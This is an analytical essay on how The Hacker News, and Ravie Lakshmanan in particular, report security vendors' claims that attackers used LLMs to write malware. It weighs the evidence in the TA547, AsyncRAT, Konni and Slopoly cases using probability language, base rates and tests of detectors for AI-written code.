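# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on evidence that attackers use AI to write malicious code

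## Ravie Lakshmanan's reports and the claims they pass on

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist at The Hacker News, a trade news site for people who work in computer security. Many of his reports concern malware, software that attackers use to steal from, spy on or damage other people's computers. Since 2024, some of the site's malware reports have also included the claim that the attacker probably had help from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write prose and computer code on request. LLMs are one kind of generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text, code, images or sound, but people in this field mostly use the two terms interchangeably.

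The claims come from security vendors, companies that sell security products or services. A vendor's researchers analyze the malware, conclude that an LLM probably wrote some of it, and publish their reasons. The Hacker News then reports the finding. Anyone judging the evidence has to check both the vendor's reasoning and how the news report presents it.

### From programming to security reporting

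On his personal site, Lakshmanan lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering and a dual master's in journalism and computer science from Columbia University. He worked as a programmer for the IT services company Infosys and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, reported on financial technology and cryptocurrencies for *Financial Planning*, and built news products as a software engineer at the news site Scroll.in. His listed projects include a spam classifier, a neural network that summarises news articles and an analysis of Russian troll accounts on Twitter. So he can read code and has some experience with machine learning on text, although none of the projects is malware analysis.

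Lakshmanan was reporting on security by about 2019, at the technology site The Next Web. His stories there covered a breach of the Macy's website and 146 flaws in apps that came pre-installed on Android phones. One early story described fraudsters who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and trick a manager into transferring $243,000.

The biography is undated. In a copy stored on 17 November 2025, Lakshmanan lists current posts at The Hacker News and at Logically, a British fact-checking company, where he gives his role as disinformation researcher and senior analyst of open-source intelligence (research from publicly available material). The Logically post may have ended before then. UKTN reported in *AI fact checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) that Kreatur had bought Logically's technology, brand and key assets in a pre-pack administration, a sale that an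 insolvent company arranges before administrators take over.

He continued to write for The Hacker News. Malpedia, a library of malware research at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists him as the author of *North Korean Hackers Exploit PowerShell Trick to Hijack Devices in New Cyberattack* (2025) and of articles for the site as late as January 2026. On 18 September 2026 he had the byline on The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026).

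Lakshmanan did not write every malware report on The Hacker News. Swati Khandelwal, for example, wrote *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). The stored copy of an April 2024 article on the hacking group TA547 has no byline, so it can be credited only to the site.

### The parts of an attack

An attack usually involves several pieces of code from different sources, and it matters which piece the LLM allegedly wrote. The TA547 case is a clear example because the attack chain is short.

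In March 2024 dozens of German organisations received emails that posed as invoices from the retailer Metro. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* attributed them to TA547, a label for a threat actor, the person or group behind an attack. Vendors use such labels because they often do not know who the people are. Each email had an archive attached, and opening the file inside it ran a script, a short program stored as readable text. The script was written in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, and it started the main malware. Security researchers call such a script a loader or dropper, and the malware that does the harm the payload. The payload here was Rhadamanthys, an information stealer, a program that collects things like passwords from the victim's machine.

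Proofpoint's researchers suspected an LLM of writing the loader. They raised no such suspicion about the email or about Rhadamanthys, which several criminal groups use. Saying that TA547 attacked German companies with "AI-written malware" would mislead people, because the attack used a possibly AI-written script to deliver an ordinary stealer.

Comments are notes in code for human readers, which the computer ignores. Obfuscation means deliberately making code hard to read, and researchers often have to undo it before they can see comments or anything else about how the author writes.

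### How a report is built

Lakshmanan's September 2026 article follows the site's usual form. It opens with the finding that a financially motivated threat actor had built PhantomRaven, an information stealer, and spread it through npm, a public registry from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made code. The second paragraph quotes the vendor CrowdStrike, whose analysts concluded that the developer "likely wrote the malware using a large language model". They based this on wordy comments, placeholder code and a statistical analysis of tokens, the fragments into which LLMs divide text.

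Two other companies, Koi Security and DCODX, first drew attention to PhantomRaven in October 2025, when they found more than 100 malicious packages. Lakshmanan explains what the program collects, lists account names that CrowdStrike connected to the operator, and quotes the researcher Maddie Stewart on one of the operator's claims. The operator has been active since November 2022 and claims to be a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds security flaws and collects rewards from the affected companies.

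The April 2024 article by The Hacker News (2024) follows much the same order: Proofpoint's finding, a quotation, TA547's history since 2017 and the attack chain. It then adds short items on other attacks, introduced with "The development comes as". These items draw on three more vendors (Binary Defense, Cofense and Malwarebytes) and give readers a sense of what else was happening that week, but they have nothing to do with LLMs and provide no evidence about Proofpoint's suspicion. Neither article quotes anyone outside the vendor on whether an LLM wrote the code.

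When Lakshmanan writes in his own voice, he can claim more than his sources do. Near the end of the PhantomRaven article, he writes that the likely use of an LLM "once again highlights" that threat actors are increasingly adopting the technology, "compressing the time and effort it takes to pull off such campaigns". He gives no source for the trend or for the reduced effort. The CrowdStrike judgment he quotes is only about how one developer wrote one program.

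Reports of this kind can still include caveats. In a December 2026 article for The Hacker News, Khandelwal also relied on a single vendor's research, from JFrog, but told readers that nobody had established how many victims there were and that the researchers had not observed what happened on a live victim's machine.

Vendors have more than one commercial interest in these claims. A new kind of threat attracts attention. Proofpoint's technical post had a title about German organisations and Rhadamanthys, but the press release on the same research, *Threat actor TA547 uses suspected LLM-generated PowerShell script to target organisations* (2024), moved the LLM into the headline. Vendors can also use the coverage as publicity. Silent Push keeps a news page under Lakshmanan's name with ten of his headlines from March to May 2025. Security vendors also buy advertising on The Hacker News. On 28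 November 2026, its front page had an advertisement for Reco's AI security product among the news items.

Vendors also have a commercial interest in reassuring customers. In its post on TA547, Proofpoint assured readers that the origin of malware would not affect the company's ability to detect it, because its products look at what code does. That may well be true, particularly for a loader that behaves like any other, but it is also what a company with existing detection products would like customers to believe. Vendors' findings are still useful, because they have the samples and the staff to analyse them, and often nobody else does. But their commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to the clues a vendor provides than to its general statements about the threat.

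### Three claims in one phrase

"AI-written malware" can mean that a model produced the code, that a particular threat actor used the model, or that using it made the attack more effective. People tend to assume that one claim follows from another, but each needs separate evidence.

Evidence that an AI model wrote malicious code can come from the code itself or from records of how someone made it, such as plans or logs of requests to a model. Researchers relied on comments and names in the code for two scripts from 2024, TA547's loader and one that delivered AsyncRAT, a remote-control program. They had records of the development process for the VoidLink malware in 2026.

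Even proof that an LLM wrote the code would not show who prompted it. Criminals copy from each other and from public sources, so the person who prompted the model and the person who sent the emails may be unconnected. Proofpoint acknowledged that TA547 might have used an LLM to write or rewrite the script, or might have copied it from somebody else who had. A researcher therefore also needs evidence that the attacker created the code. CrowdStrike has a stronger case here than Proofpoint because its analysts think the operator who spread PhantomRaven probably also developed it. If they are right, signs of an LLM in the code are evidence that the operator used one.

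The claim about effectiveness is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing the malware with similar malware that people wrote unaided. Useful measures would include how long each took to build, how many victims it reached and how often defences missed it. PhantomRaven's operator claims to have collected bounties from at least nine organisations. If true, that would suggest the scheme made money, but we still wouldn't know how the operator would have done without an LLM. In the TA547 case, Proofpoint said the suspected LLM script changed neither what the malware did nor how well it worked.

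*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, gives the broadest figures. It covers 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, from programs that only used an AI brand's name to LLM-generated code and software that uses a model as it runs. Only 12 were found on computers protected by the company's Cortex XDR product. About 97% appeared only in sandboxes (isolated test machines) and on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. Most were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. McBroom concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

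Kovacs (2026) covered this study under the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, which claims more than the count of 12 can support. A success rate is the share of real attacks that succeed, and most of these samples were never part of a real attack. The count does not measure the speed of development either. A collection of malware with known links to AI also leaves out any LLM-written code that nobody recognised, and that code might be more competent. The study is good evidence that AI-made malware was not reaching Palo Alto Networks' customers in large numbers in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether an LLM helps the attackers who use one.

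### What "suspect" and "likely" commit a vendor to

Vendors rarely state flatly that an LLM wrote something. They "suspect" it, or find it "likely" or "highly likely", and readers have to guess how strong a commitment that is. The best-known attempt to fix such words to numbers is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of that directive, analysts who express a likelihood must choose from one of two sets of terms:

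| Probability | Preferred terms, set one | Preferred terms, set two |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

"Likely" is weaker on this scale than it may sound, since an analyst who uses it at the bottom of its range would be wrong 45 times in 100. "Highly likely" is not on the list. It mixes the two sets of terms, which the directive discourages, and the nearest listed terms, "very likely" and "highly probable", both mean 80–95%. "Suspect" is not on the list either and has no assigned range. It means that someone has a reason to believe something, without indicating how strong that reason is.

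The directive binds US intelligence agencies, not private companies, so these numbers are useful for comparison but not for determining what a vendor meant. Proofpoint gave no scale of its own. In one post, its writers described the same script as one they "suspect" an LLM generated, as "likely LLM-generated content" and as "potentially LLM-generated code". Of these terms, only "likely" has a value on the ICD 203 scale. CrowdStrike's judgment on PhantomRaven, as The Hacker News quotes it, also includes no percentages.

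CrowdStrike's wording could also mislead readers. Its analysts called LLM authorship "likely" and, in the same sentence, called this "an assessment made with high confidence". The directive distinguishes likelihood, the chance that a judgment is true, from confidence, which concerns how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Read strictly, CrowdStrike's sentence means that there is a 55–80% chance of LLM authorship and that this estimate is well supported. A hurried reader will probably take "high confidence" to mean that CrowdStrike is nearly sure. To avoid such confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence.

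The headline's claim that the bounty hunter "Likely Used LLM" also depends on two uncertain judgments. CrowdStrike wrote that the developer likely used an LLM, and separately that the operator likely developed PhantomRaven. If each "likely" meant 55–80% and the two judgments were independent, the chance that both are right would be between about 30% and 64%. CrowdStrike may have meant something stronger by "likely" in both cases, but it gave no scale, so readers cannot tell.

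Printing a scale would give readers only limited help. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 people, tested several ways of showing readers the ICD 203 numbers. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average without a guide, and 66% with one of the formats that supplied the numbers. Intelligence analysts often ignore the system too. One who had written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of those assessments used it.

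## Two 2024 scripts judged by their comments and names

In April 2024 Proofpoint suspected an LLM of writing TA547's loader. In September HP Wolf Security, HP's security business, made a similar claim about scripts that installed AsyncRAT, the remote-control program. Researchers at both companies relied on how the scripts looked, especially the comments, which malware authors seldom leave in. Neither company had a record of anyone asking a model for the code.

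### The TA547 loader

The example email that Proofpoint published has the German word for "invoice" and a number as its subject line. It came with a password-protected ZIP archive containing a Windows shortcut file. Opening the shortcut made PowerShell run a script from a remote server. The script decoded a copy of the Rhadamanthys stealer embedded in it and ran it in memory, without saving it to disk.

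Proofpoint's researchers had to undo some obfuscation to read the script. Above each component they found a "grammatically correct and hyper specific" comment, marked with a pound sign as PowerShell requires. They considered such comments typical of LLM output and unusual in code by criminals or legitimate programmers. Ilascu's article for the news site BleepingComputer, *Malicious PowerShell script pushing malware looks AI-written*, quotes Daniel Blackford, Proofpoint's director of threat research. Blackford said that developers' own comments are usually cryptic, or at least unclear and ungrammatical, while nearly every line of this script had a comment in impeccable grammar.

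The argument has some force, because an attacker gains nothing by explaining the code to whoever finds it, whereas a chatbot is answering a person who may need the explanation. The obfuscation complicates this a little, since whoever obfuscated the script left the comments in place. An attacker might have run a finished script through an obfuscation tool without editing it first, and that script could have come from a chatbot, a colleague or a tutorial.

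Proofpoint's researchers also told BleepingComputer that they had "high to medium confidence" that an LLM wrote the script, partly because of their own experiments with models that write code. Their post used the weaker word "suspect". Ilascu gives no details of the experiments.

Besides the possibility that TA547 had copied the script from another LLM user, the post itself acknowledged that it is difficult to confirm whether malicious content comes from an LLM. It also said that the script had not changed the malware's function or effectiveness, or how security tools defended against it.

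Proofpoint also claimed that LLMs can help threat actors understand and reuse more sophisticated attack chains, but it cited no evidence from this campaign. TA547 had been active since 2017 and had already delivered several other stealers and remote-control programs, so it probably did not need an LLM to understand a loader.

### The Hacker News's version of the TA547 finding

Vumetric's *TA547 Phishing Attack Hits German Firms with Rhadamanthys Stealer* (2024), an index entry for the Hacker News article, gives its headline and its date, 11 April 2024. The headline leaves AI out, as did the title of Proofpoint's post, whereas BleepingComputer built its headline around the script that "looks AI-written". The body of the article follows Proofpoint closely, with a few changes:

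| Point | Proofpoint | The Hacker News |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Researchers "suspect" an LLM, and the comments suggest one | Quotes "suspect", and writes that the comments raise "the possibility" of an LLM |
| Position of the comments | "above each component" | "for each instruction" |
| Contents of the locked archive | A shortcut file | Another ZIP archive |
| Copying from another LLM user | Included | Included |
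| Difficulty of confirming AI origin | Included | Left out |
| No change in function or efficacy | Included | Left out |

Some of these differences hardly matter. "Each instruction" suggests denser comments than "each component" does, but it is close to what Blackford told BleepingComputer. The second ZIP archive looks like a mistake, since a Proofpoint quotation later in the same article mentions compressed LNKs, which are shortcut files. If anything, the site claimed less certainty than its source.

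The omissions do more harm. The Hacker News called copying "the alternate hypothesis", which leaves readers with two explanations that both involve an LLM. But a person could have written the script and its comments, a possibility covered by Proofpoint's remark that AI origin is difficult to confirm. The Hacker News left out that remark, so readers can infer this possibility only from the site's phrase "may have been generated".

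The Hacker News ended its account of TA547 with Proofpoint's statement that the campaign gives insight into how threat actors are "leveraging likely LLM-generated content". In the next paragraph of its post, Proofpoint warned that the script made no difference to how the malware worked. The article left out that warning, so its readers would think that attackers had started to use LLMs without learning that this had given the malware no new abilities.

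An ordinary news story could include the caveats. In *AI-generated code potentially used in new Rhadamanthys campaign*, SC Media quoted the first caveat in full and reported that the stealer itself was unchanged.

### The AsyncRAT scripts

The second case began in early June 2024, when HP's software isolated a French email attachment disguised as an invoice. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) describes the attachment as a web page with a password prompt. It used HTML smuggling, which hides a file inside a web page so that the browser unpacks it on the victim's computer. HP's researchers did not have the text of the email, so they tried passwords until one worked. They recovered an archive containing a script in VBScript, another scripting language for Windows. This script started a chain that went through a JavaScript file and a PowerShell script and ended with AsyncRAT.

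HP's researchers were surprised to find that the VBScript and the JavaScript were not obfuscated and had comments throughout describing what each line did, "even for simple functions". Based on the scripts' structure, comments, and function and variable names, HP thought it "highly likely" that the attacker had used generative AI to develop them.

AsyncRAT is open-source software that anyone can download, so the attacker had to develop only the delivery chain, as HP pointed out. As with TA547, the suspected AI code delivered an existing payload.

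The French names first appear in the press release, where HP (2024) listed "native language function names and variables" among the clues. SecurityWeek's *AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild* reported that the script was in French, which malware writers don't usually use. The names are a weaker clue than the comments. The campaign targeted French speakers, and an attacker who speaks French might well name things in French. A chatbot would probably do the same if prompted in French, so the names could have come from either.

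Structure is not much better as a clue. Patrick Schläpfer, a principal threat researcher at HP, told SecurityWeek that the VBScript was "neatly structured", but plenty of human programmers write neatly. The comments are therefore most of the evidence. SecurityWeek wrote that without them it would be almost impossible to judge whether AI had generated the script.

HP used firmer words in the press release than in the report. It announced in the headline that it "Uncovers Evidence of Attackers Using AI to Generate Malware", and wrote in a summary point below that the clues "all indicate the threat actor used GenAI". HP dropped "highly likely" but kept some softer phrases, such as "believed to have been written with the help of GenAI". Readers could also take "malware" in the headline to mean the payload, AsyncRAT, which nobody at HP suggested AI had written.

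### Why a look-alike script is not proof

According to SecurityWeek, HP's researchers tested their theory by producing a script with their own generative AI, and the result had a very similar structure and similar comments. SecurityWeek described this as short of absolute proof but reported that the researchers were confident. The test does not appear in HP's own report.

Journalists had already tried much the same thing with TA547's loader. Ilascu reported that BleepingComputer asked ChatGPT-4 for a comparable script and got similar comments and variable names. SC Media tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and all three added detailed comments to each section of their code.

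These tests show that a model can produce code like this, and perhaps that it often does. To work out whether a model wrote a particular script, a researcher also needs to know how often people write such code and how many attackers were using LLMs.

Suppose, for illustration, that models wrote 100 of every 1,000 scripts of this kind in 2024, and that 80 of those 100 had full, tidy comments. If 2% of the 900 human-written scripts (18) also had such comments, a script with them would have an 82% chance of coming from a model (80 out of 98). If 10% of the human-written scripts (90) had them, the chance would fall to 47% (80 out of 170). Getting a model to generate a similar script gives a researcher some evidence about how often models write such comments, but none about how often people do.

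HP relied on experience to judge how often people comment their malware. Its researchers wrote that genuine comments in malware are rare because attackers want their code to be hard to understand. The researchers have seen a great deal of malware, so their judgment is a real reason to lean towards AI. But HP gave no count, and comments may be less rare among beginners, who often start from tutorials and other people's examples. Such examples tend to have a comment for every step, and models learned to write code partly from similar material.

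Asking a model for comments, or describing the discovered script closely, will also produce a closer match. SecurityWeek did not report what HP's researchers asked for, which model they used or how many attempts they made. In a more informative test, analysts would have sorted a mix of scripts of known human and machine origin without being told which was which.

SC Media submitted the part of TA547's script visible in Proofpoint's screenshot to two AI-content detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Both classified it as mostly human-written, but classified the scripts from the three chatbots as mostly AI-generated.

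This sample is too small to establish how well either tool works on PowerShell. But it counts somewhat against the argument from resemblance, because the detectors separated TA547's script from the chatbots' scripts, which had looked alike to the journalists. One possible explanation is that a person wrote the original code and an LLM later tidied it and added the comments, which would fit Proofpoint's phrase "write (or rewrite)".

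### Two paragraphs in a story about DCRat

HP published its report on 24 September 2024. Three days later, The Hacker News (2024) mentioned the finding in the last two paragraphs of an article about a different attack that used HTML smuggling to infect Russian speakers with DCRat, another remote-control program. The stored copy of this article, like that of the TA547 article, has no byline.

The headline, which still appears on The Hacker News' topic page *HTML Smuggling*, mentions DCRat and Russian-speaking users but not AI. The label above the story is "GenAI / Cybercrime". Nothing the site reported about the DCRat attack involved generative AI, so a reader drawn in by the label would have had to read to the end to find out what it referred to.

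The Hacker News wrote of "malicious campaigns that have likely leveraged generative artificial intelligence". HP had described one campaign and called AI involvement "highly likely". Most readers would take the site's "likely" as a weaker claim than HP's, though the site applied it to more than one campaign.

The plural is the more misleading change, because several campaigns would suggest a trend. HP had not used the plural in September, though it later did so itself. Its next quarterly report (HP Wolf Security, 2025) referred to "campaigns delivering AsyncRAT" in the second quarter of 2024, and described newer activity in which the HTML files had signs of generative AI.

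The site then quoted two consecutive sentences from the summary that HP Wolf Security (2024) had posted online, one listing the clues and the other asserting that the activity "shows how GenAI is accelerating attacks and lowering the bar for cybercriminals". The Hacker News added no comment and no second opinion. It also left out the opening of the summary, where HP acknowledged that there had been "limited evidence" of attackers using generative AI to write malicious code.

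Readers of those two paragraphs could not have weighed the clues for themselves. They learned that the comments were suspicious, but not that nearly every line had one, that the scripts lacked the usual obfuscation, or that AsyncRAT is free to download.

Other outlets handled the same finding differently. Dark Reading's *GenAI Writes Malicious Code to Spread AsyncRAT* presented it as fact in its headline and first sentence. The Hacker News was more careful. The Stack's *GenAI malware has been discovered in the wild, researchers claim* attributed the finding to researchers in its headline and quoted a Reddit user who called the AI use "speculative at best" and expected antivirus software to block such an attack. An anonymous comment is weak evidence against HP's analysis, but it let readers know that people disputed the finding.

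### Authorship, use and effect

Both cases moderately support the claim that a model wrote the code. Full, fluent comments are unusual in malware, and chatbots write them routinely. It is reasonable to think that an LLM more likely than not wrote each script, but HP's "highly likely" is hard to justify without knowing how often human-written scripts have such comments.

The evidence that the attackers themselves used a model is weaker. Proofpoint acknowledged that TA547 might have copied its script. HP did not raise that possibility, and concluded from the style of the scripts that "the threat actor used GenAI". The French names give HP's conclusion some support, because a script in the language of its intended victims is less likely to have been copied from an English-language source. It could still have been copied from another French speaker.

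The two companies suggested opposite answers on whether AI made the attacks more effective. Proofpoint said it had not done so for TA547, at least in terms of how the malware behaved and how it was detected. An LLM might still have saved TA547 some time, but Proofpoint did not try to measure that.

HP's answer was yes, and Schläpfer went further in the HP press release, saying that AI would allow "novices without coding skills" to write scripts and "launch more damaging attacks". His claim is plausible because AsyncRAT is free, so the only part of the attack that still took work was the delivery chain, which HP thinks AI helped to write. An attacker who could not program might have been unable to build that chain without AI.

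But HP did not know who the attacker was or what they could do unaided. SecurityWeek suggested that the untouched comments might mean the attacker was a newcomer, and supported this with the common view that AI lowers the barrier for newcomers. Using the case as evidence for that view would therefore be circular. The attacker had also encrypted the hidden file without making any mistakes, which fits poorly with a complete beginner. SecurityWeek wondered whether AI had helped with that too, but HP's report contains no evidence on this.

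The attack also does not seem to have required much skill. Alex Holland, another principal threat researcher at HP, told SecurityWeek that HTML smuggling requires no programming expertise, that the attacker needed only one server, and that this was "a low grade attack". If he is right, AI made an already easy attack easier. HP's report gives no development time to support the claim that the attack was "accelerated", and it names no victims. HP's product isolated the attachment its researchers examined, and they did not report any AsyncRAT infections.

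## Later claims from code style and how reliable such clues are

Two vendor reports from early 2026 again cited code style as evidence that an LLM wrote malicious code. The suspect code gave attackers control of a computer, whereas in the 2024 cases it only delivered existing malware. Both vendors also had more specific clues than tidy comments.

### The placeholder comment in Konni's backdoor

Konni, a threat actor linked to North Korea, has been active since at least 2014, mostly against targets in South Korea. In January 2026, Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* described a phishing campaign against software developers who work on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Victims received an archive of what looked like project documents. A shortcut file in the archive led to a PowerShell backdoor, a program that lets attackers run commands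 remotely.

The backdoor was heavily obfuscated, but the underlying code opened with a clear description of its purpose and was neatly divided into sections. Check Point's researchers found both features unusual in malware, but wrote that clean structure and comments "alone are not sufficient" to show AI origin. They gave more weight to the comment "your permanent project UUID" beside an identifier (a UUID is a long string used as a unique label). They considered this wording highly characteristic of LLMs, which often add instructions for filling in placeholders.

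The word "your" makes the comment better evidence of AI use than tidy code is. Attackers who comment their own code might explain what a step does, but they have little reason to tell themselves which identifier is theirs. A chatbot writes for someone else, so instructions like this are normal in its output.

People also write code for others to use, so the comment could have come from a tutorial, a template, or a developer who prepared the script for colleagues or customers. Check Point wrote that such comments are common in "AI-produced scripts and tutorials", which could include tutorials written by people. If it does, copying from one is a serious alternative to AI generation.

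Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, described a similar problem in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. She often sees placeholder names in malware that suggest its author took example code from the internet, either by hand or through an LLM. Konni's comment is an instruction, which is probably a better sign of a chatbot than a placeholder name, but someone could also have copied it from the internet by hand.

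The comment also cannot show how much of the backdoor a model wrote. Check Point linked the campaign to Konni through the structure of the shortcut file, a reused file name and script names from earlier attacks. These clues are evidence of who ran the campaign, but not of who prompted a model.

Check Point's certainty varied within its post. It presented AI generation as a fact in the title and key findings, wrote in the analysis that the script "strongly indicates" AI-assisted development, and referred in the conclusion to the "apparent use" of an AI-written backdoor.

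The Hacker News (2026) covered the research the following week under the headline *Konni Hackers Deploy AI-Generated PowerShell Backdoor Against Blockchain Developers*. Its opening sentence was just as definite, but much further down it wrote that "there are indications" of help from an AI tool. The headline and opening sentence were firmer than Check Point's analysis, and the later passage was weaker. The German news site heise also used a definite headline, *North Korean cybercriminals are using an AI-generated PowerShell backdoor*, but wrote directly below it that the backdoor "appears to be programmed by AI".

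The Hacker News listed the modular structure, the documentation and the placeholder comment together, but left out Check Point's warning that the first two were weaker evidence than the comment. Its readers could therefore think all three were equally strong evidence.

### IBM's clues in Slopoly

In March 2026 IBM X-Force, IBM's threat research team, published its findings on a PowerShell backdoor it named Slopoly. A criminal group that IBM tracks as Hive0163 had used it during a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* called the malware "likely AI-generated" and gave several reasons:

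- The script had extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables.
- It contained a function that nothing in the script used, which IBM thought might be left over from repeated rounds of work with an LLM.
- A comment called it a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", although the script could not change its own code while running, as polymorphic malware does. (C2, or command and control, is the system attackers use to send orders to infected machines.)

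IBM considered the false description of Slopoly as polymorphic a strong indicator that an LLM wrote it. This fits a familiar fault of LLMs, which may label code with a requested feature that it lacks. But criminals also exaggerate what their tools can do. IBM thought that a program it did not recover probably generated each copy of Slopoly and might vary their function names and settings. A human developer might loosely call that polymorphic. Unused functions are also common in code that people have revised several times.

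Taken together, the clues make it seem reasonable to call LLM authorship "likely". Some of IBM's further inferences are weaker. IBM judged the script "mediocre at best" and concluded that a "less advanced model" had probably produced it, but poor instructions to a better model or clumsy editing afterwards could have had the same result.

IBM also wrote that attackers can now develop malware "in a fraction of the time it used to take", but it had no record of how long Slopoly took to develop. It is also unclear how much the backdoor contributed to the attack. Hive0163 used it to keep access to a server for more than a week, but the group had other backdoors in the same intrusion, and IBM could not recover any commands sent through Slopoly. IBM's researchers suspected that the group was testing it during a real attack.

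The Hacker News was more careful here than it had been with Konni. Its first sentence called Slopoly "suspected" AI-generated malware, and it reported "signs" that an LLM had helped. It also included IBM's remarks that the malware was "relatively unspectacular", that the model was unknown, that the script was hardly polymorphic, and that AI-generated malware posed no new or sophisticated technical threat.

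The article left out the unused function, the "mediocre at best" verdict and the inference about a weaker model. It cited the "Polymorphic" comment as a sign that the script belonged to a C2 framework, without saying that IBM saw the false description as evidence of an LLM. Near the end, the article dropped its hedging and added Slopoly to "a growing list of AI-assisted malware" alongside VoidLink, for which researchers had records of the development process.

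### How a clue's weight depends on the base rate

None of these vendors said how common AI-written malware was to begin with. This share, the base rate, can change the conclusion even if the clue stays the same. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

P(AI | comments) = P(comments | AI) × P(AI) ÷ [P(comments | AI) × P(AI) + P(comments | human) × P(human)]

The left side is the probability that a script with full, tidy comments is AI-written. P(AI) is the base rate. Suppose 60% of AI-written scripts and 5% of human-written scripts have such comments. These percentages and the base rates in the table are invented for illustration.

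| Out of 2,000 scripts | Half are AI-written | 5% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written with comments | 600 | 60 |
| Human-written | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Human-written with comments | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a commented script is AI-written | 92% | 39% |

In both columns, the comments are 12 times as common in AI-written scripts as in human-written ones. But when AI-written scripts are rare, humans still write most of the scripts that contain the comments. If attackers took up LLMs between 2024 and 2026, an analyst who saw the same comments in both years could reasonably be more confident in 2026 that AI wrote the script.

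The rule also explains why Check Point was right to treat the placeholder comment as stronger evidence than neat structure. If 20% of AI-written scripts contained an instruction like Konni's but only 0.5% of human-written ones did, the instruction would be 40 times as common in AI-written code. Even with a base rate of 5%, a script containing it would then have a 68% probability of being AI-written. A clue can be good evidence even if most AI-written code lacks it, as long as people hardly ever produce it. These numbers too are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often human malware authors write such instructions.

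Clues that tend to occur together are weaker evidence than the same number of independent clues. If two independent clues were each 12 times as common in AI-written code as in human-written code, the pair would be 144 times as common. But a programmer who writes full comments probably also chooses clear names and handles errors properly. IBM's first group of clues may therefore be little more than one clue, that Slopoly looks like professional code.

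### Tests of detectors for AI-written code

Testing software that detects AI-written code on files of known origin gives error rates, which vendors' judgments lack. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small language model, one on human-written code and the other on AI-written code. Their detector compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token in a file, then combines the results into a score for the file.

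The detector was tested on 11,773 files that contained at least some AI-generated code and 2,541 that people had written. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the human files by mistake, the best version caught 48.4% of the AI-involved files. It did much worse on files that mixed human and AI code, catching only about one in nine of those where AI had written less than a fifth of the lines.

If those rates held for malware and 5% of scripts involved AI, a flagged script would have about a 72% chance of involving AI. That is higher than the invented comment test's 39%, mainly because the detector wrongly flags fewer scripts. The false-alarm rate was also low on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, of which the detector's different versions wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%.

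The version that judges single lines was far less reliable, wrongly flagging about 17% of the lines in those older files. All the code tested was ordinary software, and Xu and colleagues describe their main results as an upper bound on what to expect in practice.

Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested two other detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, which were made specifically for code. Both labelled almost everything AI-written. They still scored 50% for accuracy, no better than guessing, because each comparison had equal numbers of human and AI programs. A malware analyst could not rely on such a detector to confirm a suspicion of AI use, because it would label almost any code AI-written.

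Djire also asked general-purpose LLMs to judge whether AI had written the code. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the AI programs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 between 33% and 71%. When Djire told the models to examine comments, names and similar features first, Claude improved but GPT-5-mini got worse. The test was small, with only 18 human-written programs, and its AI code came from older tools such as Code Llama, so the exact percentages matter less than how much they vary. A detector that works on one model's code may be of little use on another's.

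Li, S and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT-Android*, ran two detectors, GPTSniffer and GPTZero, on the source code of Android malware from GitHub. The detectors flagged some specimens from before 2018 as LLM-assisted. Li and colleagues acknowledged these as errors, but also thought that the rise in flagged specimens from 2017 to 2018 broadly matched milestones in the development of language models. No language model of the time could have written a working Android app, so the rise is better evidence of a problem with the detectors than of LLM use.

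The two detectors also disagreed about individual files. For one file from 2024, GPTSniffer gave a 99.9% probability of AI generation, while GPTZero classified it as mainly human-written. Li and colleagues declined to conclude that an LLM had helped write any particular specimen.

### The code that nobody recognises

Even if researchers could identify LLM-written comments perfectly, they could only judge code that still has comments. An attacker can delete them in seconds, and a script without them may never attract suspicion. Researchers therefore cannot work out how many attackers use LLMs from the number of known cases alone. Ten cases could mean that ten attackers used an LLM and all left the comments in, or that a thousand did and 990 deleted them.

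One version of Xu and colleagues' detector found 47.1% of AI-involved files when its score included comments, but only 21.4% when the researchers left them out. A score based on comments alone found 22.9%. An attacker who deletes the comments could therefore evade a good detector more often than not, and would have an even better chance against an analyst who relies mainly on comments.

Compiling a program turns its source code into instructions for the processor and also removes the comments. Kaye told Zorz that analysts of compiled malware can still look for uniform, well-spelled log messages but lose much of the other context. IBM likewise expected LLM-generated malware to be much harder to spot when compiled than in scripts like Slopoly.

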